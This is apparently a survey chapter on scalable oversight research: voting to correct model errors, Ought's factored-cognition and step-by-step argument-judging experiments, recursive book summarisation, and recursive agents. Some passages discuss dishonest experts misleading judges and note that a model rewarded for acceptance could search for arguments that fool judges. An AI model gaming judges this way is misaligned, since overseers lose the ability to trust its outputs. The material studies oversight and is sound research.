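The self-training experiments by Lee and colleagues contain both sorts of error. On ordinary addition, models that trained on all their own labels got worse after a few rounds and then collapsed. For multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, single models averaged 31% accuracy, but the labels that survived the vote among five models were 93.3% correct. Most of what the models got wrong individually was thus different from one model to the next. (The vote also threw away every problem on which the models disagreed, so it did not produce correct labels for those.)

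Most of the wrong answers that survived the vote were too short, often because they skipped steps. The five models shared this fault even though they had started from different random seeds. Lee and colleagues removed it with a separate rule that discarded short answers. They could write this rule only because they had noticed the pattern.

### A million steps without an error

At depth 20, the exponent in the compounding formula is 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575. This is also the number of moves needed to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models that wrote out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

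Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. They ran the full decomposition without training the model, so they did no distillation.

Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model was asked for the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt, so no prompt had to include the full history of hundreds of thousands of moves. Anchan and Sen's model includes a penalty for such handoffs because summaries lose information, but in this puzzle the strategy, the position of the disks and the last move are enough to work out the next move.

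For every move, the system kept asking the model until one answer had k more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, where p is more than one half, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and a task with s steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power s. If p is 99%, a million-step task has about a 34% chance of success with k = 3 and a 99% chance with k = 4. Without voting it would have practically none. In the earlier example with 31 steps and 1% errors, a lead of just two votes at each step would raise accuracy from 73% to 99.7%.

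The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. At p = 99% and a target of 95% success, increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million raises k from three to four. The cost grows this slowly only if each call handles a small step. If each call makes m moves, two calls agree only when all m moves match, and the cost grows exponentially with m. Giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the whole task over 10,000 times as expensive.

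The actual run used k = 3. Nearly all moves were settled within the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues had earlier run the model twice on 10,000 random moves to test whether its errors coincided, and found no move that it got wrong both times. Because the model made roughly one error per thousand moves, that test could rule out widespread overlap between errors, but it could easily miss a few unusually difficult moves in a million.

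The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because both suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers over that length were wrong about 10% of the time. When Meyerson and colleagues checked what would have happened with looser rules, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected by chance.

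### Errors that copies share

One wrong step can make the whole task fail. If the model gets a move right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting with k = 3 picks the right move 23% of the time, and raising k to 4 lowers this to 16%. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that, in practice too, majority voting made results worse on problems that a model usually gets wrong.

According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as more samples from one model vote, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. That share may be well below 100%. Whether the most common answer is right also determines whether training can average out an overseer's errors.

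*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the limit on majority-vote accuracy when voters' errors are partly shared. In its model, a hidden score determines each vote, and the scores have correlation ρ. If each voter is right with probability p, an infinitely large majority is right with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 99% and ρ = 0.5, voting can reduce the error rate from 1% to no lower than 0.05%. That would be good enough for a tree with 31 steps, but a million-step task would still have about 500 errors.

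Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) compared three models that judged how real events had turned out, each with about 82% accuracy. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But the errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, and the vote was less accurate than that. The models had often retrieved the same ambiguous or misleading evidence.

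The Hanoi result also relies on a decomposition known in advance. Every prompt included a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out instructions, not whether it can work out the steps itself. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a preliminary system that uses some model calls to propose ways to split a problem and others to vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

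The voting rule counts two answers as agreeing only if they are identical, so it would not suit many tasks even if a decomposition were available. There are many correct ways to write a short program, and DIANOIA reports that voting among five samples raised accuracy on a set of small Python problems by only 2 percentage points. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) notes that tasks with no criterion for a correct step, such as open-ended writing, may have no suitable decomposition at all. Christiano intended discussion among copies for this kind of task, but neither Möhn's experiments nor the Hanoi run tested it.

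### When the tree does not fit into one call

Even with perfect labels, distillation is limited because one call to a network does only a fixed amount of computation. Evans and colleagues noted this limit for exponentially large trees.

Some tasks have a shortcut. For example, the binary digits of n determine the nth move in the Towers of Hanoi, so a model could learn to give move 500,000 without working through the earlier moves. But where there is no shortcut, X's accuracy must drop beyond some depth. In the compounding formula, ε jumps at that depth, which lowers accuracy at every level above. Voting is unlikely to help much, because all the copies have the same limited capacity.

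Evans and colleagues suggest falling back on amplification in such cases. The system first gets a quick answer from a single call. If that answer seems unreliable, the system splits the question and makes several calls. It could learn when to do this by running both methods during training and comparing them. Or it could rely on X's confidence if X is well calibrated, meaning about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. During training, the fallback would keep labels accurate at depths where single calls fail. After training, it would let the system spend more time on harder questions.

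The number of calls depends on how often X needs help. If X needs to split a fraction f of questions at every level, each into two, the expected number of calls per question is 1/(1 − 2f) for f below one half. This gives 1.25 calls when f is 10% and 5 calls when f is 40%. Above one half, the number of calls again grows exponentially with depth, and distillation no longer avoids the computation needed for the full tree.

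Evans and colleagues proposed this as a project for others and did not test it. It would depend on X recognising its own failures, including on unfamiliar questions, where a model's confidence may be least reliable. It also assumes that the slower answer is better, which fails if the overseer has a systematic fault, because splitting the question again would take longer and repeat the fault.

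## Splitting tasks among people who see only one piece

In the puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi, the experimenters already knew a correct way to split the task. For an open-ended question, somebody has to find one, and each piece has to make sense to a worker who sees nothing else. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done by combining many small contributions from workers who don't know the whole task.

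Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer questions that take a bit of research, but probably not one about a field of physics they have never heard of. Suppose the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The result is HCH with a time limit for each person.

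Factored cognition requires self-contained subtasks. Someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem should be able to do it without knowing that the problem involves physics. Ordinary teams also divide up work, but their members usually know what the whole project is.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this from 2018 to 2020 with people in place of the model, because machine learning systems could not yet do open-ended reasoning.

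### Programming in relay

In relay programming, each player worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to a new player. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, suggested the game. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the games played between September and November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that automatically checks answers to puzzles requiring both mathematical insight and a working program. A simple example is to find the number of ways to write 100 as the sum of two or more positive integers.

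The game drew 103 programmers, who spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four of them, or 10%.

That figure is hard to interpret. A slightly earlier count by Ought (2018) gives 281 turns, or about seven per problem, so the average problem got about 70 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 got at most 40 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so many of the failures may just be relays that stopped too early. The experiment had no comparison group of people working alone, and Ought notes that some players couldn't have solved these problems under any conditions.

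The results on individual problems are more informative. On one called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, but the problem still counted as unsolved. The longest relay had 41 players and took almost seven hours. They made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code survived to the end. By then the program was large, and the bug was difficult to find in ten minutes.

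A player who commented on Goldhaber and Evans's post remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading them sometimes took the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a piece that could be done without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

### Trees of questions

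In the relay, participants worked one after another, and nobody had to split the task. Ought's other experiments used a web app called Mosaic, in which participants asked subquestions that other participants answered without seeing the rest of the tree of questions. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In most sessions, participants had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few.

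This slowdown is less of a problem for iterated amplification itself, because training never runs a whole tree at once, but it makes the idea hard to test with people. Ought therefore added "oracles", participants with full information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. The oracles stood in for a successfully trained X.

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. In one experiment, a judge had to find out what the writer of an album review thought of the music, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the review gave different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts replied to each question, and a new judge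 used the same procedure to decide which reply to believe.

The trees grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without answering the top-level question. Ought had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies that emerged suited only album reviews and the game's particular rules. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, and it decided to devise strategies in house and test them on smaller trees.

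### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020) published the result in January as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, which the expert had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim whether it was true or false, writing subclaims to support it and choosing quotes from the review to support each subclaim. A second expert picked further quotes to undermine each step.

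The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step in its tree passed. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the judge usually looks at the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

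One tree, in Ought's simplified version, had this claim at the top:

- The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached the whole world even though China banned the film.

Four subclaims supported it, each with its own quotes:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political message about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
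3. The reviewer describes how politically charged the reception was.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading in spite of the Chinese ban.

This gives judges five steps to check, one for each of the four subclaims and one for the inference from them to the claim. The inference fails even if all four subclaims are true, because none of them specifies what the reviewer was glad about. The reviewer welcomed the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals could only be quotes from the review and no such quote describes a flaw in someone else's argument.

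Ought collected 2,722 judgments and compared three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes. At depth 2, they saw one step of a tree with subclaims.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The totals differ, presumably because two trees had too few judgments at depth 2.)

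These accuracies are inflated because Ought chose its settings for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. One setting determined which estimate to use, from the most sceptical to the most trusting, and the other determined how high that estimate had to be for a claim to be accepted. Ought chose both separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping over 80% of the accepted claims true. This probably raised even the 55% at depth 0, because those judges were guessing. They got 20 of 51 claims right when they had to choose between true and false.

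At depth 2, judges accepted only one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. Ought does not consider this evidence of a real difference, and some of the depth-2 judges had more text to read.

The best setting at depth 2 used almost the lowest estimate for each step, so one sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55%. The judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert thought the statement false, and voting can't correct a bias that most judges share.

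When every sceptic has a veto, each added step is another chance to reject a true claim. At depth 2, trees had about 4.2 steps and 42% of the true claims passed. If the steps passed or failed independently, each good step had about an 81% chance of passing, and a true claim with 20 such steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Larger trees could still do better if their steps were much easier to judge, but the trees in the experiment weren't large enough to test this.

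### Unsplittable tasks, bad splits and lost context

A group working this way can fail for at least three reasons. The task may not split into self-contained pieces, the workers may split it badly, or they may lose information when passing it from one piece to another.

Lost context seems to have caused much of the trouble in the relay. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* shows how context can be lost, using the example of a worker who has to find 351 × 5,019 and asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019. If the same worker continues when the answers arrive, they have had extra time to think while waiting, which gets round the time limit. If a new worker takes over, any thoughts the first one didn't write down are lost. That doesn't matter here, because the question and the two subanswers, 1,505,700 and 250,950, are enough to finish the sum. The Hanoi prompts worked for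 the same reason. But a player who takes over a half-finished program with ten pages of notes also needs to know why the code looks as it does and which parts to distrust.

Lost context also makes mistakes harder to notice. As Ought points out, each worker may do something that looks sensible given what they can see, and the task as a whole may still fail because nobody can see all of it.

The film reviews provide more evidence of bad splits. To study the errors, Ought used a less extreme setting, under which the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees, such as ambiguous claims and needlessly specific subclaims, contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections. For eight of the nine false claims, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing, as in the tree about the Chinese ban. Better-trained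 experts and smaller steps, which Ought suggested but did not try, might fix this.

The best candidates for tasks that can't be split are claims whose evidence is spread thinly across a text. One review described a film's heroine getting stuck in traffic, looking after a racist in a nursing home and having a stranger spoil the plot of her book. The whole paragraph made the film sound good, although no single sentence was much evidence of its quality. In another tree, workers defended the false claim that a film was about high-school activists, using quotes that called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered across the review and didn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal. It is hard to tell whether this task can't be split or the workers just needed more space to communicate. Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence.

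Failed attempts to split a task can't prove that no good split exists, because someone may still find one. There is stronger evidence that people don't find good splits quickly, even for a one-page review.

### People in place of the model

Unlike the 2018 puzzles, these experiments let Ought test whether people can split a question in ordinary language and whether the pieces still lead to the intended answer when nobody sees the whole. This is because no algebra guarantees that the parts of a claim about a reviewer's opinion add up to the right answer. However, Ought used an expert's opinion as its measure of the intended answer, and it later found the truth ambiguous for five of the twelve rejected true claims.

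Nobody trained a model on such trees, so the experiments don't show whether one could learn from them. Training could average out some of the random disagreement between judges, as it did for Möhn's unreliable overseer, but it would preserve mistakes that most judges make. Copies of a model could share conventions that strangers in a relay have to work out as they go, but they would also miss the same things.

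Training would also make the judges' task harder. Ought's employees wrote only one argument for each false claim, and the judges still accepted nine false claims out of 25. A model rewarded for getting claims accepted could try thousands of arguments and keep the kind that worked, like the one about the Chinese ban.

In a separate project, Ought did train GPT-2, an early language model, to imitate how people split estimation questions, for instance by dividing the volume of a frog by the volume of one of its cells. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time.

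Ought concluded that judging arguments step by step can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even with one to five steps. It hoped eventually to show that accuracy improves with depth, so that a tree of depth 5 could settle claims that a tree of depth 2 could not. Ought had been similarly cautious about the relay. The organiser later said they couldn't conclude much about the larger question, since the problems, the teams or the software could have been to blame.

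Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists no later experiment of this kind. Ought turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. In 2022 Ought returned to factored cognition with a tutorial on writing programs that split a task into calls to a language model. Language models replaced the workers, but a programmer again decided in advance how to split the task.

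## Summarising whole books from summaries of their parts

In September 2021, OpenAI published the first large test of recursive decomposition training on ordinary language. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. People had done all the work in Ought's experiments, but here they only supplied training labels, each for one small part of a book, and the model did the summarising. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the project as a test of ways to supervise models on work that takes too long to check.

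GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, so it had to read a novel in pieces. Newer models can read most novels in one call, so the method is now obsolete as a way to summarise books. It is still useful as an experiment because people who had read the whole book judged the results.

### Cutting up the book

A fixed program does the splitting. It cuts the text into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries together for the model to summarise again, until only one summary is left. For a typical novel of over 100,000 words, the decomposition tree looks like this:

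| Level | What the model reads | Maximum length of summary | Number of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | A few |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

The recursion depth is three. At each step the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. When it reaches page 5, it therefore has an outline of pages 1 to 4 but no information about later pages.

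The tree of summaries reduces about 120,000 tokens to fewer than 400. A detail reaches the final summary only if the model keeps it through four rounds of selection, and at the lower levels the model's input doesn't include the end of the book.

### Training one model for every level

Every step has the same form, with text going in and a shorter text coming out, so a single model can do all of them. Wu and colleagues tried separate models for levels 0 and 1 and found that one model worked better. They trained it as follows:

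1. The best model so far summarises everything below a chosen step, which produces the input for that step.
2. A labeller reads the input and writes a summary. The model learns to imitate these demonstrations.
3. The model writes two summaries of the same input, and a labeller picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the summariser to score higher with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitates people.

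They repeated this over many rounds, beginning with the opening passages of books. Next they added the first step at level 1, and they call this step and its passages the first subtree. They trained on the full tree only later.

Each step was trained separately. The reward for summarising a passage did not depend on whether the summary was useful for writing the higher-level summaries, and nobody scored summaries of whole books during training, so there was no external reward.

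The method saved labour. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single step. In the time it took to collect about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. Comparisons were also quicker than demonstrations, taking about 1.8 minutes rather than 6.5 for a passage at the bottom level. A smaller model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one that imitated 20,000 demonstrations.

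Wu and colleagues present the method as a version of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. It includes the amplification step of iterated amplification but not the distillation step, since the finished model still needs over 200 calls to summarise a book. It also falls short of recursive reward modelling. In Leike and colleagues' example of the fantasy novel, the helpers assist a person who is judging the novel itself, whereas here the helpers' summaries replaced the book. The instructions told labellers to judge each summary only against the text that the model had been given.

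### How readers rated the summaries

For the main test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

The best version of the 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Human-written summaries averaged about 6, according to OpenAI, so the model was still far behind on average. Reinforcement learning produced significantly better summaries than imitation alone in this model, and a smaller improvement in one with 6 billion parameters.

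Labellers most often reported that summaries confused characters, and next most often that they missed the point of the book. *In an Instant* is a novel narrated by the ghost of a girl, Finn, who watches over her family after dying in a car crash. One of the model's summaries, which readers rated 2, leaves out the ghost and says the crash kills Finn's best friend, Mo, but has Mo at a wedding two paragraphs later. The model had apparently lost track of who was narrating and given Finn's part to Mo. Another low-scoring summary, of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, never mentioned that he became president.

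Results on existing benchmarks looked better but are harder to interpret. BookSum scores a summary mainly by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference written by a person. The 175-billion-parameter models beat the earlier systems by roughly 3 to 4 points on these counts, for example 43.2 against 39.5 for single words. However, because the models' final summaries were much shorter than the references, the team joined the summaries from one level down and submitted those instead, so the scores don't measure the last and hardest step.

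The other benchmark, NarrativeQA, has questions about books and film scripts. A separate model answered them using only the summaries and scored about 21 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. The best earlier system scored 32, and OpenAI had to correct its original claim about this result. GPT-3 did extremely well on the questions with no summary at all, presumably because it had memorised the books or pages about them, so a high score on well-known books may be weak evidence of reading. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. Other models acting as judges usually rated summaries made from the full text higher, but for *Hamlet* and *Ulysses* they often gave higher ratings to summaries written from memory.

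### Good steps and weaker books

Readers' ratings of whole-book summaries were significantly lower than labellers' ratings of any single kind of step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

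The training method could make such a mistake worse. A labeller at the next level would have seen the proposal in the input and nothing to contradict it. Because a proposal is important, the labeller would probably have preferred a summary that kept it, even though that summary would misrepresent the book.

Wu and colleagues discuss a version closer to Leike and colleagues' proposal, in which labellers would judge a summary against the original pages and use the lower summaries only as an aid. They liked the idea but thought it impractical with GPT-3's short context. OpenAI later gave people model-written critiques to help them evaluate summaries of short texts, and these people found 50% more flaws in the model's summaries than people without help. This is recursive reward modelling in a fuller sense, though only one level deep and on texts that people could have judged by themselves.

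Training on the upper levels did not help with accumulated errors, although it should have. Models trained only on the first subtree, which covers a book's opening pages, did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. This is a good sign for generalisation, because the first-subtree models could handle levels they had never trained on. But the extra labels did not improve the results, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons. One is that labellers agreed less often when the summaries they had to read were incoherent, so the labels got noisier towards the top. Another is that the bottom level made up only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks, although it accounts for roughly nine in ten steps in a real tree. Neither explains why the last model got worse at every level, and the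 team could not rule out a bug.

Was the tree at fault, or the model's work within it? Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a way to separate the two. They express the quality of the final result, as a fraction of the ideal, as a product of three ratios:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

Here ρ_task is the fraction of the ideal quality that remains if every part is done perfectly and combined as well as possible. It is below 1 when splitting the task loses something. The factor ρ_agg is the fraction of that quality that remains when the real way of combining the parts replaces the ideal one, and ρ_model is the fraction that then remains when the model's own parts replace the perfect ones. If each factor were 0.9, the result would have 73% of the ideal quality.

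The book experiment measured only the product. Estimating ρ_task would require people to write every summary in the tree. Wu and colleagues considered this far too expensive as a way of making training data, but it might have been feasible as a one-off test. At the speeds they measured, people would take around 27 hours to write the tree for one book. Trees for 40 books would therefore take about as long as two people per book had already spent reading and summarising those 40 books.

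Xu and colleagues could not measure the factors directly either, but they varied the size of the pieces into which they split texts of 128,000 tokens. Summaries by models from 2024 overlapped more with reference summaries when the models worked in pieces than when they summarised the text in one call. Splitting failed when the task was to name a masked character from a script, because the clues were spread over the whole dialogue. Summarising a novel's plot is probably more like the summarisation task, and describing its characters is probably more like identifying the masked character.

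### Two pipelines that people could inspect

One advantage of a decomposition tree is that a person can find the step that failed. Two 2023 projects examined this with language models that followed a decomposition they had not been trained on.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe work at Ought on answering questions about scientific papers. A person writes a simple program of calls to a language model, compares its answers with known correct ones, finds the step responsible for the failures, and improves or splits that step. The starting point was a program that picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. Accuracy on unseen test papers improved as follows:

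- Describing the placebo in a medical trial went from 25% to 65%, on 20 cases.
- Reporting how well participants stuck to the treatment went from 53% to 70%.
- Answering questions about language-processing papers went from 38% to 69%, using the method developed for the medical trials.

For the question about adherence to the treatment, Reppert and colleagues also tested the program with the right paragraphs supplied, and accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. About half of the original errors therefore came from finding the evidence and half from writing the answer. The book experiment did not separate errors in this way. Many of the remaining errors were answers that did not give people what they wanted. For example, the model would write that adherence was "generally good" and leave out the figures. A few worked examples fixed this better than splitting the task further did.

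The program used two methods to decide whether a trial had used a placebo. The first listed the groups of participants, described each and asked whether any was a placebo group, much as the researchers did. The second asked every paragraph's text whether the trial had used a placebo and pooled the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, and almost all of the gain came from the second method. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%.

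Inspecting the steps helps only if the final answer depends on them. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this with an early Anthropic model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model would generate subquestions about when each band formed, then compare the dates. In one condition, it answered the subquestions in separate contexts, without seeing the original question. In another, it wrote the subquestions and answers in one continuous text. The researchers compared both conditions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

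| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed when the reasoning contained a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering subquestions separately seems to matter more for resisting suggestions than the subquestion format does. A model that is asked only "When did The Shins form?" can't be swayed by a user's guess that it never sees. Writing the subquestions in one text made the model more suggestible than ordinary reasoning did.

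However, accuracy fell by about 4 points, partly because some subquestions made no sense on their own. A decomposition is more informative to an inspector when a planted mistake changes the final answer more often, but accidental mistakes probably then change it more often too.

Wu and colleagues could often trace a fact in a book summary back to a passage, but the model also used information from its training. When they replaced many of the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still expanded "you-know-who" to Voldemort.

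### Reading the whole book at once

By 2024, context windows had grown enough to make splitting optional. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested models with windows of 128,000 to a million tokens on whole novels. Splitting is still common for longer texts, usually through prompts alone. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two standard methods: merging summaries level by level, as in the 2021 study, or updating one running summary after each piece. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) adds source text back during merging, which addresses the problem of the mistaken marriage proposal.

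A book that fits in a model's context window may still be too long for the model to follow reliably. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) found that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of novels beyond 64,000 tokens. *LongNovel* (2026) asked models whether a summary of a long stretch of fiction contained factual errors. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 was right 74% of the time and DeepSeek-v4-flash 83%; guessing would score 50%. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and may do better.

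*LongNovel* also tried splitting the check. The system compared each short segment of a summary with the most relevant part of the text, and accepted the summary only if every segment passed. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 75%, about the same as without splitting, while the older DeepSeek-v3 fell from 67% to 50%. Requiring every segment to pass has the same drawback here as it had with Ought's judges.

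### What a reader would have wanted

The clearest evidence comes from a small side experiment by Wu and colleagues. They took 100 questions from NarrativeQA and reran the tree for each one, telling the model at every step to answer the question or else summarise whatever was relevant to it. By their own count, the final text answered 29 of the questions correctly, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries.

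The tree could carry much information that the ordinary summaries had dropped. Training rewarded the summary that was best for its own passage, which isn't necessarily the best one for the step above. That step may need a minor detail that becomes important 200 pages later. For a mystery, it might help if the model reread the early chapters knowing who did it. The program in the 2021 study couldn't go back, but later researchers have trained agents to choose what to read and delegate.

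Themes are harder to summarise this way. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds up through details too small to belong in any chapter's summary. A model could search every passage for signs of resentment, but it would first need a reason to look, which would normally be the impression left by reading the book.

Labellers also complained that the summaries read like lists of events. Such a list can be accurate without conveying what the book is about. This may be why non-fiction did better. The test included only six non-fiction books, and all six were among the eleven with the highest average ratings. A chapter of history usually states its point, which can then be included in each higher-level summary, but the point of a novel may not appear in any one chapter.

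## Training agents to hand subtasks to copies of themselves

A hand-written rule chose the subquestions in the 2018 puzzles, and a fixed program split up the novels. By 2024, several systems let language models decide how to split a task, and from 2025 researchers also trained models to do this better. These models work as agents, which act in steps, such as running code or searching the web, and see the result of each step before choosing the next. A recursive agent can also start a copy of itself on a subtask and use the copy's answer.

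### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way for models to work on texts far longer than their context windows. A program stores the text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's input, and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes code that reads parts of the text, splits it and passes the pieces to further language model calls. A short loop can make thousands of these calls, and their answers go into new variables that the model can process with more code.

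The method can work without training. One benchmark asks questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored close to 0 out of 100 when it read the list directly. With the list in a Python session, it scored 44 without subcalls, 58 with one level of subcalls and 76 with three. More than half of the improvement came from using code, and the rest from recursion.

In theory, depth can matter even more. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that a model with a fixed number of levels of recursion can do no more than one that manages a single context, for instance by summarising it. With unlimited depth, the same small context is enough for exponentially long computations.

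Some models handled recursion badly. On a benchmark that requires adding up facts from a long text, Qwen3-Coder scored 48 with one level of subcalls but only 26 with two. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and the extra level gave it more chances to do so. It also launched thousands of subcalls for basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method on two other open models, with 20 questions per condition. Without recursion, DeepSeek v3.2 found a phrase in a long text every time. Its accuracy fell to 85% with one level of recursion and 70% with two, and the average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Asked in one question for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, it answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. On the benchmark of adding up facts,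 one level of recursion raised DeepSeek's score from 0% to 42%, but Wang found that the 0% came from answers in the wrong format, so the higher score may not reflect much improvement in reasoning.

Choosing a good split was part of the difficulty. On a set of long maths problems, GPT-5.2 solved 26% by itself and under 6% as a recursive language model. With hints about how to split the problems, it solved 32%.

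Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 filtered transcripts of a larger model working this way. The small model's scores improved by a median of 28% across four benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks. But a model that learns by imitation mostly picks up the larger model's way of delegating, whether or not the larger model delegates well.

### A reward for every agent in the tree

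Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used reinforcement learning instead, so that models could learn from their own attempts. Their agents also work in a Python session, where they can call a function that starts a copy of the agent on a subtask with a fresh context. The parent agent decides what to ask for, in what format, and whether to run several copies at once. Copies can start further copies, up to a depth limit.

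Each attempt at a task produces its own decomposition tree, which Gandhi and colleagues call an execution tree. The root is the agent working on the original task, and every other node is a copy working on a subtask. They all share the same weights, so one model has to learn both to delegate and to do delegated work.

Every agent gets its own reward. If an agent has the task X and starts n children on the subtasks c₁ to cₙ, its reward is

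R(X) = s(X) + λ × [s(c₁) + … + s(cₙ)] / n

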